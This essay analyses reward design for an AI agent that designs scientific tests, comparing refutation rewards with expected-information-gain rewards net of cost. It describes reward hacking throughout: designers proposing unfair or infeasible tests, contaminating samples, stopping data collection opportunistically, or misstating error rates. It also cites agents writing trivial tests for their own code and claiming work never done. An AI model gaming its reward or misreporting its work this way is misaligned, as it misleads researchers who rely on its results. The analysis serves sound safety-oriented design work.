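# Rewarding AI test designers for expected information gain net of cost

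## Paying a test designer for refutations or for information

An AI system for scientific discovery proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments to test them, and revises the hypotheses when the results come in. Developers can have one agent, the *proposer*, put forward hypotheses, such as that a certain compound blocks a certain enzyme, and another, the *test designer*, choose the experiments. They can reward the test designer whenever a hypothesis fails its test, or they can reward it for the information a test is expected to yield, minus the cost of the test. The second approach goes back to a 1956 statistics paper.

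"Paying" a test designer here means rewarding it through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a number (the reward), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the developer never had in mind, so the main thing a model learns can be how to exploit a small flaw in the way the reward is defined.

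### Why the designer is a separate agent

An agent that writes both the hypothesis and the test can score well by writing an easy test. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in programming, where a single model may write both a program and its unit tests (small checks that run the program on an input and compare the output with the right answer). If the model can see the program while it writes the tests, it writes trivial ones, because the reward for passing outweighs the penalty for weak testing. Hiding the program prevents this, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to that program. Wang and colleagues instead trained two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for making programs fail. The second model can safely read the code it tests, since it gains nothing by writing easy tests.

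Research agents also tend to be lenient when checking their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Lee and colleagues list lenient self-verification among the recurring weaknesses in the agents' working records. Their benchmark supports the split only indirectly, because it has no separate tester for comparison, but it does show that an agent's approval of its own work is currently weak evidence that the work is sound.

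The design step gets particularly little scrutiny. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents typically confirm that the code has run and that some score has changed. Few check whether only the variable under test differed between the conditions. If an agent changes both the method and the dataset, it cannot attribute the change in score to the method.

### The refutation reward

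The case for paying a designer to refute draws on the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled his unease in the Vienna of 1919 with the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler, who found confirmations everywhere because their theories could be made to fit any event. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly outwards. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing their positions with those in photographs taken at night. A definite absence of the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations will find them for nearly any theory, and that every genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it.

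In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models guess a hidden rule by testing examples, and found that the models often chose examples that fit their current guess over ones that might refute it. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) call for a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents help to produce from existing data, under which the agent's main job would be to look for ways the claim could fail.

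A *refutation reward* turns this advice into a training signal. The designer earns the reward only if the hypothesis fails its test. Suppose the proposer claims that a compound blocks an enzyme. A reasonable test compares the speed of the enzyme's reaction with and without the compound, at a dose where a blocker ought to work. If the claim is true, it will usually pass this test, and the designer will earn nothing. The designer can earn the reward more often by requiring that the reaction stop completely at a millionth of that dose. Hardly any real blocker could do that, so this is an *unfair test*, meaning one that a true hypothesis would fail about as often as a false one.

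Or the designer might demand an atom-by-atom film of the compound settling into a single enzyme molecule, which the laboratory does not have the equipment to make. This is an *infeasible test*, one that nobody can carry out with the means available. It never produces a result, so whether it earns a reward depends on how the scorer handles missing results. A scorer that counts "did not pass" as "failed" will reward it, and one that uses a language model to predict the result may do so too. A scorer that rewards only completed experiments will not, but the laboratory still wastes the round.

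An experiment by Fa and Culjak shows how easily an agent told to refute a claim can appear to do so. They gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no such link, and required both to use defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second reported no association. Fa and Culjak present this as a warning about agents that can support whatever story they are asked for. It is also a warning about agents whose job is to refute claims, because the second agent's analysis was too imprecise to refute this one. In the same units, its interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. By a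 rough calculation from those figures, an analysis that imprecise would miss a real effect of this size about two times in three.

Popper's own account does not support such tests. His risky predictions follow from the theory, so a true theory can survive them, and the eclipse plates could have either matched the prediction or contradicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he also insisted that people agree in advance which observations would count as a refutation, and that he allowed that measurement error can produce a conflict that is only apparent. A reward based only on refutation is given for any failed prediction, whether or not these conditions are met.

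Developers can try to restore them with a *validity check*, which is separate from the reward for failure and checks that a test is correct and can be run. Wang and colleagues run each generated test against a program they already know to be correct. They discard tests that crash or repeat an earlier one, and correct any wrong expected answers. This works well for programming exercises that come with a solution. A laboratory experiment has no solution to check against, because its purpose is to find one.

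It may also help to give the refuter a theory of its own to defend. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which two agents advocate rival theories. Each agent is prompted to design an experiment whose outcome its own theory predicts and the competitor's does not, so a test that every theory fails would not qualify. The agents are not trained with a reward for doing this, but the requirement is similar to that of an information reward, which also requires rival hypotheses to predict different results.

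### Expected information gain

To reward a test designer for information, a developer needs a scorer, a program that tracks the probability of each hypothesis under consideration. The list of rival hypotheses is the *hypothesis set*, and their probabilities before the test are the *prior*. The scorer also needs an *outcome model* (statisticians call it the likelihood), which gives the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis. After the test, the scorer applies Bayes's theorem by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one. The new probabilities are the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next experiment in a series.

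The scorer then needs a measure of how unsure it is, and the standard choice is *entropy*. For hypotheses with probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

in units called bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if one is certain it is zero.

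The *expected information gain*, or EIG, is the amount by which a test should reduce this uncertainty on average. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the gain from one result as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Since nobody knows the result in advance, they average over the possible results, each weighted by its predicted probability. For hypotheses h, a test t and results y,

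EIG(t) = H(h) − Σ p(y | t) H(h | y, t)

where the sum runs over the possible results.

Suppose the scorer assigns a 50% probability to the hypothesis that the compound blocks the enzyme. The sensible test described earlier shows a slower reaction 90% of the time if the compound is a blocker, and 20% of the time, through noise or contamination, if it is not. The overall probability of a slower reaction is therefore 55%. A slower reaction would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 82%, and an unchanged reaction would lower it to 11%. The remaining entropy would be 0.68 bits after a slower reaction and 0.50 bits after an unchanged one, or 0.60 bits on average when weighted by their probabilities. The entropy before the test was one bit, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits.

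The designer can earn that amount before anyone has run the experiment, and it earns the same whichever way the result falls. The *realised information gain*, which the scorer can compute only afterwards, does depend on the result. Here it would be 0.32 bits for a slower reaction and 0.50 for an unchanged one, so in this case the refuting result teaches more. An information reward does not disregard refutations, then. It counts them, before the fact, for what they would teach. (A single realised gain can even be negative, when a surprising result leaves a confident scorer less sure than before. The expected gain never is.)

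The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to reason with:

EIG(t) = H(y | t) − Σ p(h) H(y | h, t)

This is the uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which hypothesis was true. In the enzyme example, the result has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and knowing the true hypothesis would leave 0.60 on average, which again gives 0.40 after rounding. In *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Loredo derives the equivalence from a theorem by Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and introduced entropy as a measure of information.

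The subtraction matters because a designer rewarded only for uncertain results could propose tossing a coin, whose result is as uncertain as possible but tells us nothing about the hypotheses. Knowing the true hypothesis would leave the toss just as uncertain, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero. The same is true of any test whose result has the same odds under every hypothesis, which is what makes a test unfair. If the noise is equally large for every test and every hypothesis, the second term is constant, and the rule reduces to what Loredo calls maximum entropy sampling, which means measuring where the result is hardest to predict.

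The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments this way in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He based his measure on Shannon's work and on the experimenter's prior knowledge, and meant it for cases in which the aim is "to gain knowledge about the world" and no decision depends on the answer. According to Loredo, Lindley later placed it within a general theory in which the experimenter picks the experiment with the highest expected utility. Statisticians have not all agreed on one measure. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets out minimal requirements for any such measure and shows that every measure that meets them captures how much the likelihood ratio varies. That ratio compares the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the observed result, and in an unfair test it stays near one whatever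 the result. So the verdict on extreme cases, at least, does not depend on choosing entropy as the measure.

Lindley's measure leaves out the cost of the experiment. Loredo notes that when experiments differ in cost, one can subtract the cost from the utility. This gives the *net information reward*, which is the expected information gain minus the cost of the test, with a conversion rate to put the cost in units of information. A developer could also divide the gain by the cost (*information per cost*) or give zero reward to any test over the budget (a *budget gate*).

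### What changes with the reward

Rewarding a test designer for expected information instead of refutations removes its reason to rig a test against a true hypothesis, because it no longer earns anything merely for a hypothesis failing. Deducting the test's cost from the reward also gives it less reason to request equipment that nobody owns. How far this holds depends on who supplies the probabilities and how reliable those probabilities are.

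Replacing a refutation reward with expected information gain also has a drawback. A refutation reward can depend on the actual result of an experiment, which can contradict every hypothesis the system has. Expected information gain is calculated entirely from the scorer's own forecasts, so the reward is subject to error under *misspecification*, when the truth lies outside the hypothesis set or the prior or outcome model is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model matches reality, and that simpler rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

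*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Two AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, looked for an unknown equation by choosing where to take measurements. The true curve had a narrow peak that the starting data missed. Smooth equations fitted to those data agreed with one another across the gap where the peak lay and differed mostly at one end of the range. GPT-6.1-Sol, which kept more closely to the places where its equations disagreed, measured inside the peak region in 1 of 32 trials. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 19. Random measurement would have reached the region 82% of the time.

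Neither agent computed expected information gain. A proper calculation would have given many of GPT-6.1-Sol's choices a low value, because the disagreements it pursued were typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement. But the calculation would not have favored measuring at the peak either, because the expected gain is zero wherever every equation in the set predicts the same value with the same noise, even if all of them are wrong.

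## Why unfair tests earn nothing under an information reward

The rule that gave no credit for measuring at the hidden peak also protects a true hypothesis from an unfair test. Simple arithmetic shows how for a test with only two results, pass and fail.

Let p be the prior probability of the hypothesis, a the chance that it fails the test if it is true, and b the chance that it fails if it is false. The overall chance of failure is

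P(fail) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If a developer pays one point per refutation, this is also the designer's expected pay. To work out the expected information gain we also need the *binary entropy*, h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability x. The second form of the EIG given earlier then becomes

EIG = h(P(fail)) − [p·h(a) + (1 − p)·h(b)]

When a equals b, the overall chance of failure has the same value, so the two terms are equal and the gain is zero for any prior.

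The graph of h(x) against x shows why the EIG is zero only then. The graph is an arch, and a straight line can be drawn between the points on it above a and b. The EIG is the vertical gap between the arch and that line at P(fail), which lies between a and b. Because the arch has no straight stretches, the gap is above zero whenever a and b differ, unless the scorer is already certain about the hypothesis.

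### Three tests of one hypothesis

Suppose again that the scorer gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that a compound blocks an enzyme. Test A is unfair, like the demand that the reaction stop completely at a millionth of the proper dose, and the hypothesis fails it 95% of the time whether or not it is true. Test B is the sensible comparison described earlier, which a real blocker fails 10% of the time and any other compound fails 80% of the time. Test C is a much more accurate version of Test B that gives the wrong result 2% of the time, whether or not the compound is a blocker.

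| Test | Chance of failing if true (a) | Chance of failing if false (b) | Expected refutation pay | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.397 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.859 |

A refutation reward gives the worthless test nearly twice as much as the best one. The designer also has little reason to improve a decent test, since going from B to C more than doubles the information but adds only 0.05 points to the expected reward.

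Spoiling a test, however, increases the refutation reward. If the designer alters test B so that a true hypothesis fails 45% of the time instead of 10%, the expected reward rises from 0.45 to 0.625, while the EIG drops to 0.097 bits. Raising a to 0.80 brings the expected reward to 0.80 and the EIG to zero. The refutation reward is highest when a and b are both 1, in which case every hypothesis fails and the test yields no information.

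In practice, an unfair test will rarely have a and b exactly equal. If a true hypothesis fails 93% of the time and a false one 97%, the gain at even odds is 0.006 bits, which even a small experiment cost would cancel out. For small differences, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of b − a, so halving the difference leaves about a quarter of the gain.

The EIG also does not depend on which result is called a "failure". If a true hypothesis failed the test 80% of the time and a false one 10%, the EIG at even odds would again be 0.397 bits, because the scorer would treat a failure as evidence for the hypothesis. Rainforth and colleagues describe Bayesian experimental design in general as maximising the expected value of some function of the posterior. A refutation reward does not fit that description, because it depends on the result's label and not on what the scorer should believe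 afterwards.

### Which hypotheses the designer goes after

A designer may also choose which of the proposer's hypotheses to test. Suppose each hypothesis passes its test if and only if it is true. For a hypothesis with probability p of being true, the expected refutation reward is then 1 − p, and the EIG is h(p).

If the scorer gives a hypothesis a 5% chance of being true, a designer rewarded for refutations can expect 0.95 points for testing it, and the expected information gain is 0.286 bits. At 50%, the designer can expect 0.50 points, and the gain is 1 bit. At 95%, the designer can expect only 0.05 points, but the gain is again 0.286 bits. A refutation reward therefore favours tests of hypotheses that already look weak, whereas an information reward favours tests of whatever the scorer is least sure about.

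Lindley's measure ignores how much depends on a hypothesis, so the priority it sets is not right for every purpose. A hypothesis with a 95% probability that a whole drug programme depends on may deserve a hard test more than one with a 50% probability that nobody plans to use.

### Rewarding a fall in belief

A developer might prefer to keep the designer on the attack and pay it for lowering the scorer's belief in the hypothesis. The reward would be the prior minus the posterior, so the designer would lose points whenever belief went up. An unfair test earns nothing under this scheme, because it leaves belief unchanged. But on average no other test earns anything either. Write H for the hypothesis and y for a result, and weight each possible posterior by the probability of the result that leads to it:

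Σ P(y)·P(H | y) = Σ P(H and y) = P(H) = p

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because the possible results cover every case. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior. In test B, a failure happens 45% of the time and lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 11%, for a gain of 0.389 points. A pass happens 55% of the time and raises it to 82%, for a loss of 0.318 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both 0.175, so they cancel.

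The average is zero under the scorer's own beliefs, but the designer's beliefs may differ. If the designer gives the hypothesis a probability of q, its expected reward is

(p − q)·(E₁ − E₀)

where E₁ is the average posterior when the hypothesis is true and E₀ the average when it is false. For test B the second factor is 0.495, so a designer that puts the hypothesis at 20% when the scorer has it at 50% can expect about 0.15 points. The reward works like a bet against the hypothesis, and the designer can win it only with a test that discriminates, since for test A the second factor is zero. But a designer that knows no more than the scorer has no reason to prefer test C to tossing a coin.

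Rewarding the designer for falls in belief without penalizing rises would restore a preference among the tests. The average reward would then be p(1 − p)·|b − a|, which is 0 for test A, 0.175 for B and 0.24 for C, so it would rank them in the right order. But the designer would again earn a reward only when belief falls, and would therefore have an incentive to make it fall.

The expected-posterior identity also limits how often a test can sink a hypothesis. The quantity 1 − posterior is never negative, and its average is 1 − p. If the posterior falls to some level t or below with probability r, those cases alone contribute at least r(1 − t) to the average, so r(1 − t) cannot exceed 1 − p. In other words,

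P(posterior ≤ t) ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − t)

If the scorer assigns a hypothesis a 90% probability, then by its own probabilities any test has at most a one in nine chance of lowering that to 10% or less. In most of those cases, the hypothesis would be false. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) gives a related result for two fully specified hypotheses. If one is true, the chance of a result that favours the other by a factor of c is at most 1/c. A fall from 90% to 10% requires a factor of 81, so a true hypothesis would have at most a 1 in 81 chance of suffering it in a given test.

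A refutation reward based on statistical significance does not protect against unfair tests. Mayo recalls a classic example in which a researcher tests whether an average is exactly zero and keeps collecting data until the result is significant at the 5% level. The researcher is certain to reject the hypothesis eventually, even if it is true. An AI designer that is rewarded for refutations and decides when to stop collecting data could do the same without tampering with the instruments.

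The bound on the posterior holds wherever the designer stops, because the expected posterior equals the prior at every step. But Mayo stresses that the 1/c result is restricted to cases where both hypotheses were fixed before the data were seen and one of them is true. A scorer that chooses the rival afterwards to fit the data loses the guarantee. So does a scorer that starts from a uniform prior over an unlimited range, and a sampler that continues long enough can then make it, too, reject a true hypothesis. A rival with free parameters is less of a problem if the scorer assigns them a proper prior in advance (one whose total probability is 1), because the rival then makes a single definite set of predictions.

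### A reward that does not depend on the result

Under a refutation reward, a designer can raise its score from zero to one by contaminating a sample, dropping inconvenient readings or declaring failure on a weak signal. None of these increases an information reward, because the EIG of a pass/fail test depends only on p, a and b, and is fixed once the designer submits its design.

Rewarding the realised information gain would bring back some of the temptation. In test B a failure gives more information than a pass, so a designer who helps run the experiment would have a mild reason to prefer failures.

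Repeating a test also earns less. Rainforth and colleagues note that the gains from successive experiments add up to the gain from the whole series, as long as the scorer updates everything in its model at each step. The expected total therefore cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, which is one bit for a single hypothesis at even odds. Test C earns 0.859 bits the first time and 0.097 the second, because little uncertainty is left by then. Under a refutation reward, running test A twenty times would earn about 19 points. An information reward reduces the value of repeats automatically, while Wang and colleagues needed a separate check to discard repeated program tests.

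### Are informative tests severe?

Popper wanted a test to be severe as well as fair, by which he meant a real attempt to find the hypothesis wrong. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter of her earlier book, Mayo summarises him as agreeing with Hume that piling up favourable instances justifies nothing, and as basing science on deductive falsification instead. This seems far from a reward computed from probabilities. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether Popper's view of science can be defended in Bayesian terms, the question Peter Milne raised in the title of a short note, *A Bayesian Defence of Popperian Science?* (1995).

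Mayo sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and there must have been a high probability that it would not have passed so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test. When a hypothesis passes a pass/fail test, the severity is b. When it fails, the claim to support is that the hypothesis is false, and the severity is 1 − a. A refutation therefore has a severity of 0.90 by test B and 0.98 by test C, but only 0.05 by test A, because a true hypothesis would very probably have failed test A too.

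A pass on test A is a fluke whether the hypothesis is true or false, even though it looks more impressive at first. A false hypothesis would have failed 95% of the time, and so would a true one. Mayo's first condition can exclude this case. In earlier work with Aris Spanos, she required the data to be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and here they are equally probable. On that reading, an unfair test cannot severely support or refute anything, which matches its information gain of zero.

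Unlike severity, EIG depends on the prior. Test C has a severity of 0.98 whatever the prior, but its EIG falls from 0.859 bits for a hypothesis at 50% to 0.217 bits for one at 95%. Mayo would not want severity to fall in the same way, because for her it measures how well a claim has been probed, not how probable it is. For a laboratory that shares her aim, an information reward would give too little reward to severe tests of claims it already believes.

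van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Bayesians can care about severity too. In their account it comes from hypotheses that make specific and sharply different predictions, and from experiments designed to tell them apart. They measure it with the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Taking the logarithm, ignoring its sign and averaging over the possible results gives the strength of evidence to expect, in either direction. With logarithms to base 2, this comes to 0 for test A, 2.54 for B and 5.61 for C, the same order as the EIG.

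Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate the value of specific predictions with an imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, psychotherapy alone and psychotherapy with the drug MDMA. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate below 50% for the first treatment and above 50% for the second, while a specific one puts the rates at 20 to 30% and 70 to 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any success rates, using data in which treatment succeeds for exactly a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second. The Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis is 4.37 with only four patients per group, while the vague hypothesis reaches 3.89 with twenty per group. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster when the data differ from its predictions, a property Popper admired in bold conjectures.

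However, their measure would be a dangerous reward for a designer. In a footnote they report Nelson's objection that it becomes infinite when a hypothesis rules out one of the results. Suppose a true hypothesis can never fail a test, and a false one fails it once in a thousand tries. The expected strength of evidence is infinite, even though the test almost never settles whether the hypothesis is true. Its EIG at even odds is only 0.0005 bits, because entropy is bounded and a very unlikely decisive result can therefore add only a little to the expected gain.

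Mayo's article is largely a reply to van Dongen and colleagues. She objects that once the data are in, a Bayes factor does not depend on how the researcher obtained them. They accept this, and say severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. She answers that severity then plays no part in judging the evidence.

When a developer rewards a test designer, I think this disagreement matters less than it does among statisticians, because the reward is for the design.

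The quantity a is the probability of refuting a true hypothesis, and 1 − b is the probability of passing a false one. These are the error probabilities that Mayo wants researchers to control, and the EIG is computed from them. Loredo describes experimental design as common ground between the Bayesian and frequentist outlooks, since even a Bayesian has to average over unobserved data.

Mayo's objection still applies to the scorer, which needs information on how the designer arrived at a result. She gives the example of a clinical trialist who finds no benefit from a treatment and then searches the data for a subgroup in which the treated patients did better. If the treatment does nothing and the trialist checks twenty independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A scorer that receives only one subgroup's result and assumes a 5% error rate will badly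 misjudge the evidence.

Mayo also objects to comparing a hypothesis with a single rival when other possibilities remain. In an example she takes from van Dongen and colleagues, one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black and so counts as overwhelming evidence for the rival claim that 90% are white. But that swan does little to rule out 30% or 60%. An information reward has the same weakness. If the only hypotheses are that all swans are black and that 90% are white, at even odds, observing one swan has an EIG of 0.758 bits. If they are instead that 80% are white and that 90% are white, the EIG is 0.014 bits, about a fiftieth as much.

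van Dongen and colleagues regard this dependence on the rival as a virtue, and criticise Mayo's measure for lacking it. They use her example of an accident at a water plant, where a leaking cooling system discharges warm water. The average reading is 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. The severity of the claim that the true temperature exceeds 153 degrees is 0.16, and it stays at 0.16 whether the normal temperature is 150 degrees or 100. They think that a reading so far above a normal 100 should count for more. Mayo replies that if the true temperature were exactly 153, a reading higher than 152 would turn up 84% of the time, so a reading of 152 is poor evidence for anything above 153. That 100 degrees fits far worse does not change this. She has the better of this exchange, since beating a hopeless rival is not much of an achievement, but her point tells against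 a badly chosen hypothesis set more than against measuring information.

### What the proofs assume

Unfair tests reliably earn zero only if the scorer has the right values of a and b. If the designer supplies these values, it can report test C's error rates for test A and earn 0.859 bits for a test that provides no information. A separate scorer prevents this, but the designer can still benefit from the scorer's mistakes. Training will tend to push the designer towards tests whose discriminating power the scorer overestimates.

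The pass/fail formula also treats "false" as a single alternative, when a hypothesis can usually be false in several ways. The compound might do nothing to the enzyme, or it might form clumps that slow the reaction without blocking the enzyme as hypothesized. Suppose a compound that does nothing fails test B 98% of the time, and one that forms clumps fails it only 10% of the time, just like a real blocker. If the scorer considers the first explanation four times as likely as the second, b averages about 0.80. Test B can then distinguish a real blocker from a compound that does nothing, but not from one that forms clumps, and the single figure of 0.397 bits does not show this. A scorer that lists the two rivals separately can give credit for a test that distinguishes them. Rivals missing from the list and wrong priors are a more serious problem, covered in the later discussion of what is lost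 without a refuter.

The proofs also assume that the scorer can calculate the EIG exactly. This is easy with two results and a short list of hypotheses. With continuous measurements the scorer usually has to estimate it, and Rainforth and colleagues explain why this is hard. The standard method simulates many results, and for each one uses a second batch of simulations to estimate how probable that result was overall. The estimate is biased for any finite second batch, and in the basic version it is too high on average. It also improves slowly. For most problems, eight times as much computation cuts the mean squared error to a quarter at best. This estimation error may affect weak but expensive tests, but it doesn't affect exactly unfair ones, because every simulated hypothesis gives the result the same probability and the estimate is exactly zero.

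A designer may still not learn to choose the tests that earn the most. If it begins by proposing only unfair tests, it will score zero on all of them, and reinforcement learning will have no better attempt to strengthen.

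## How cost and feasibility enter the reward

A designer rewarded only for expected information would choose test C over test B even if C took a month of laboratory time and B took an afternoon. The net information reward, information per cost and the budget gate all correct this, but they can rank the same two tests differently.

### Three rules for charging a designer

Suppose test B costs 2 units and test C costs 12, where a unit might be a hundred dollars or an hour on an instrument. In the table, each unit of cost reduces the reward by 0.04 bits, and each test has a budget of 10 units.

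| Test | Cost (units) | EIG (bits) | EIG minus price × cost | EIG ÷ cost | EIG under a budget gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.199 | 0.397 |
| C | 12 | 0.859 | 0.379 | 0.072 | 0 |

The difference rule favours C, while the ratio rule favours B by a factor of nearly three. The budget gate also favours B here, but would favour C with a budget of 12 units or more.

Under the difference rule, which test earns the highest reward depends on how many bits are subtracted per unit of cost. Test C yields 0.46 bits more than B and costs 10 units more, so C earns the higher reward only when the rate is below about 0.046 bits per unit. Above that rate, B earns more than C. Above 0.199 bits per unit, B's reward is negative too, and the designer does best to propose nothing. A developer who sets the rate at 0.04 when 0.05 would have been right therefore gets C instead of B.

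The ratio rule has the advantage of not needing an exchange rate between bits and cost, but it gives no point at which the designer should stop testing. If every cost doubles, every ratio halves and the ranking stays the same. The rule also overrates trivial tests. A test that yields 0.005 bits for 0.01 units scores 0.5 bits per unit, more than twice as much as B, and a designer could earn that score repeatedly while learning almost nothing. Adding a fixed overhead of one unit per test, for setting up the bench, would reduce this ratio to 0.005 and B's to 0.132.

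A budget gate suits a hard limit, since a laboratory with 10 units cannot run a 12-unit test, however the reward weighs cost. But the gate gives the designer no reason to save money below the limit, and if the limit applies only to each test, the designer can still order a hundred tests at 9 units each.

Developers can combine the rules. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learns people's preferences by asking them to compare or rank options. In each round it asks the question with the most expected information per unit of cost, updates its beliefs, deducts the cost from the budget, and drops every question that costs more than what remains. Because this gate uses the remaining budget, it limits total spending across the series.

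### A test that usually cannot be run

Test D would settle the hypothesis with certainty, but the laboratory can run it only 5% of the time. If a test runs with probability s, and this has nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true, then a missing result leaves the scorer's beliefs where they were. The expected gain is therefore

EIG = s × (EIG if the test runs)

At even odds, test D would yield one bit if it ran, but it has only a 5% chance of running, so it is worth 0.05 bits before cost. If each unit of cost subtracts 0.04 bits, D gets a positive reward only if it costs less than 1.25 units. A refutation reward that counts an unrun test as a failure would give D 0.975 on average, with 0.95 from missing results and 0.025 from real refutations. This is more than even the unfair test A received.

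If a refutation reward counted only completed runs, test D would earn 0.025. A developer could also subtract costs from the reward. These two changes would remove most of the incentive to propose infeasible tests, but they would not remove the incentive to propose test A, which anyone can run cheaply.

The ratio also depends on when the laboratory pays. If test D costs 4 units and the laboratory pays only when the test runs, its expected cost is 0.2 units and its ratio is 0.25 bits per unit. This puts D ahead of B, even though 19 attempts in 20 produce nothing. The chance of success cancels out because it multiplies both the gain and the cost. Adding a charge of half a unit for every attempt, to cover staff time, lowers the ratio to 0.071.

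A 5% chance of success can also have different implications for a second attempt. If the instrument works on one day in twenty, trying again on another day is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But if 5% is the chance that the laboratory's equipment can do the job at all, one failure shows that it can't, and repeating the test is worthless. A scorer can handle both cases by treating feasibility as an unknown and updating its probability after each attempt. If compounds that form clumps tend to jam the instrument, a missing result is also evidence, so the scorer should list it as a third outcome with its own probability under each hypothesis.

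### Where the price comes from

A bit of information has no market price, so a test's cost can't be subtracted directly from its information gain. Decision theorists avoid this problem by valuing information according to how much it improves decisions. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this approach in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), as did Ronald Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of a test is the expected payoff of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it.

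Suppose the laboratory must decide whether to develop the compound. Developing it gains 100 units if it blocks the enzyme and loses 100 if it does not, and dropping it gains nothing. At even odds, either choice has an expected payoff of zero. If the laboratory runs test B and develops the compound only after a pass, it will develop a real blocker 45% of the time and a useless compound 10% of the time, for an expected payoff of 35 units. With test C, those figures are 49% and 1%, for an expected payoff of 48. Subtracting the cost of each test leaves 33 units for B and 36 for C.

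If the stakes were half as large, B would be worth 15.5 units after cost and C 12, so which test is better depends on the stakes. No fixed value per bit can reproduce these figures. In the original example, B is worth about 88 units per bit and C about 56, because B already prevents most of the bad decisions, which leaves fewer for C's additional bits to prevent.

Some information has no decision value. If the scorer gives the hypothesis a 95% probability, test B has an expected gain of 0.089 bits. But even a failure would lower the probability only to 70%, and the laboratory would still develop the compound, so the test has no value for this decision. At 0.04 bits per unit, the difference rule would nevertheless give it a very small positive reward.

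This approach requires a developer to list the decisions and assign a payoff to each outcome. That is realistic for a drug company choosing which compounds to develop, but much less so for basic research, where often no decision depends on the answer. In that case, the developer can set the price from the budget. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) covers both fixed budgets and costs that are subtracted from the final payoff. With a fixed budget, the price is tuned until expected spending matches the budget, so a smaller budget calls for a higher price. When costs are subtracted from the payoff, the price converts the two to the same units.

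If the laboratory could always buy information elsewhere at 0.199 bits per unit of budget, then 0.199 would be the right price for the difference rule to use, because each unit spent on a test gives up that much information. At that price, test B would break even and test C would lose 1.53 bits. The difference rule picks the same test as the ratio rule when its price equals the best ratio available.

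### Information per cost in the long run

*Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (Kujala, 2016) provides the strongest mathematical support for the ratio rule, under which the experimenter always picks the test with the highest expected information gain divided by expected cost. The paper allows each test's cost to be random.

Kujala proved a simpler result in 2010. It assumes that the best available ratio is the same number α whatever the earlier results were, that the variances of the gains and costs stay below a fixed bound, and that the expected cost never falls below some positive minimum. Under the ratio rule, total information divided by total cost then converges to α with probability one, and no other strategy within the same bounds can do better in the long run. But a constant α requires a supply of information that never runs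 low, so the first assumption fails for a single hypothesis at even odds, where there is only one bit to gain.

The 2016 theorem allows the gains to shrink. It covers the estimation of a continuous quantity θ, such as how strongly a compound binds to an enzyme, or several such quantities at once. Let C be the total spent so far and Cov(θ) the covariance of the posterior near the true value, which describes how widely the remaining plausible values are spread. Under the ratio rule,

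C × Cov(θ) → (B*)⁻¹

where B* is the information matrix per unit of cost with the largest determinant that any mixture of tests can achieve. The determinant of the covariance reflects the volume of the region of plausible values, so in the limit no strategy can shrink that region further for the same money.

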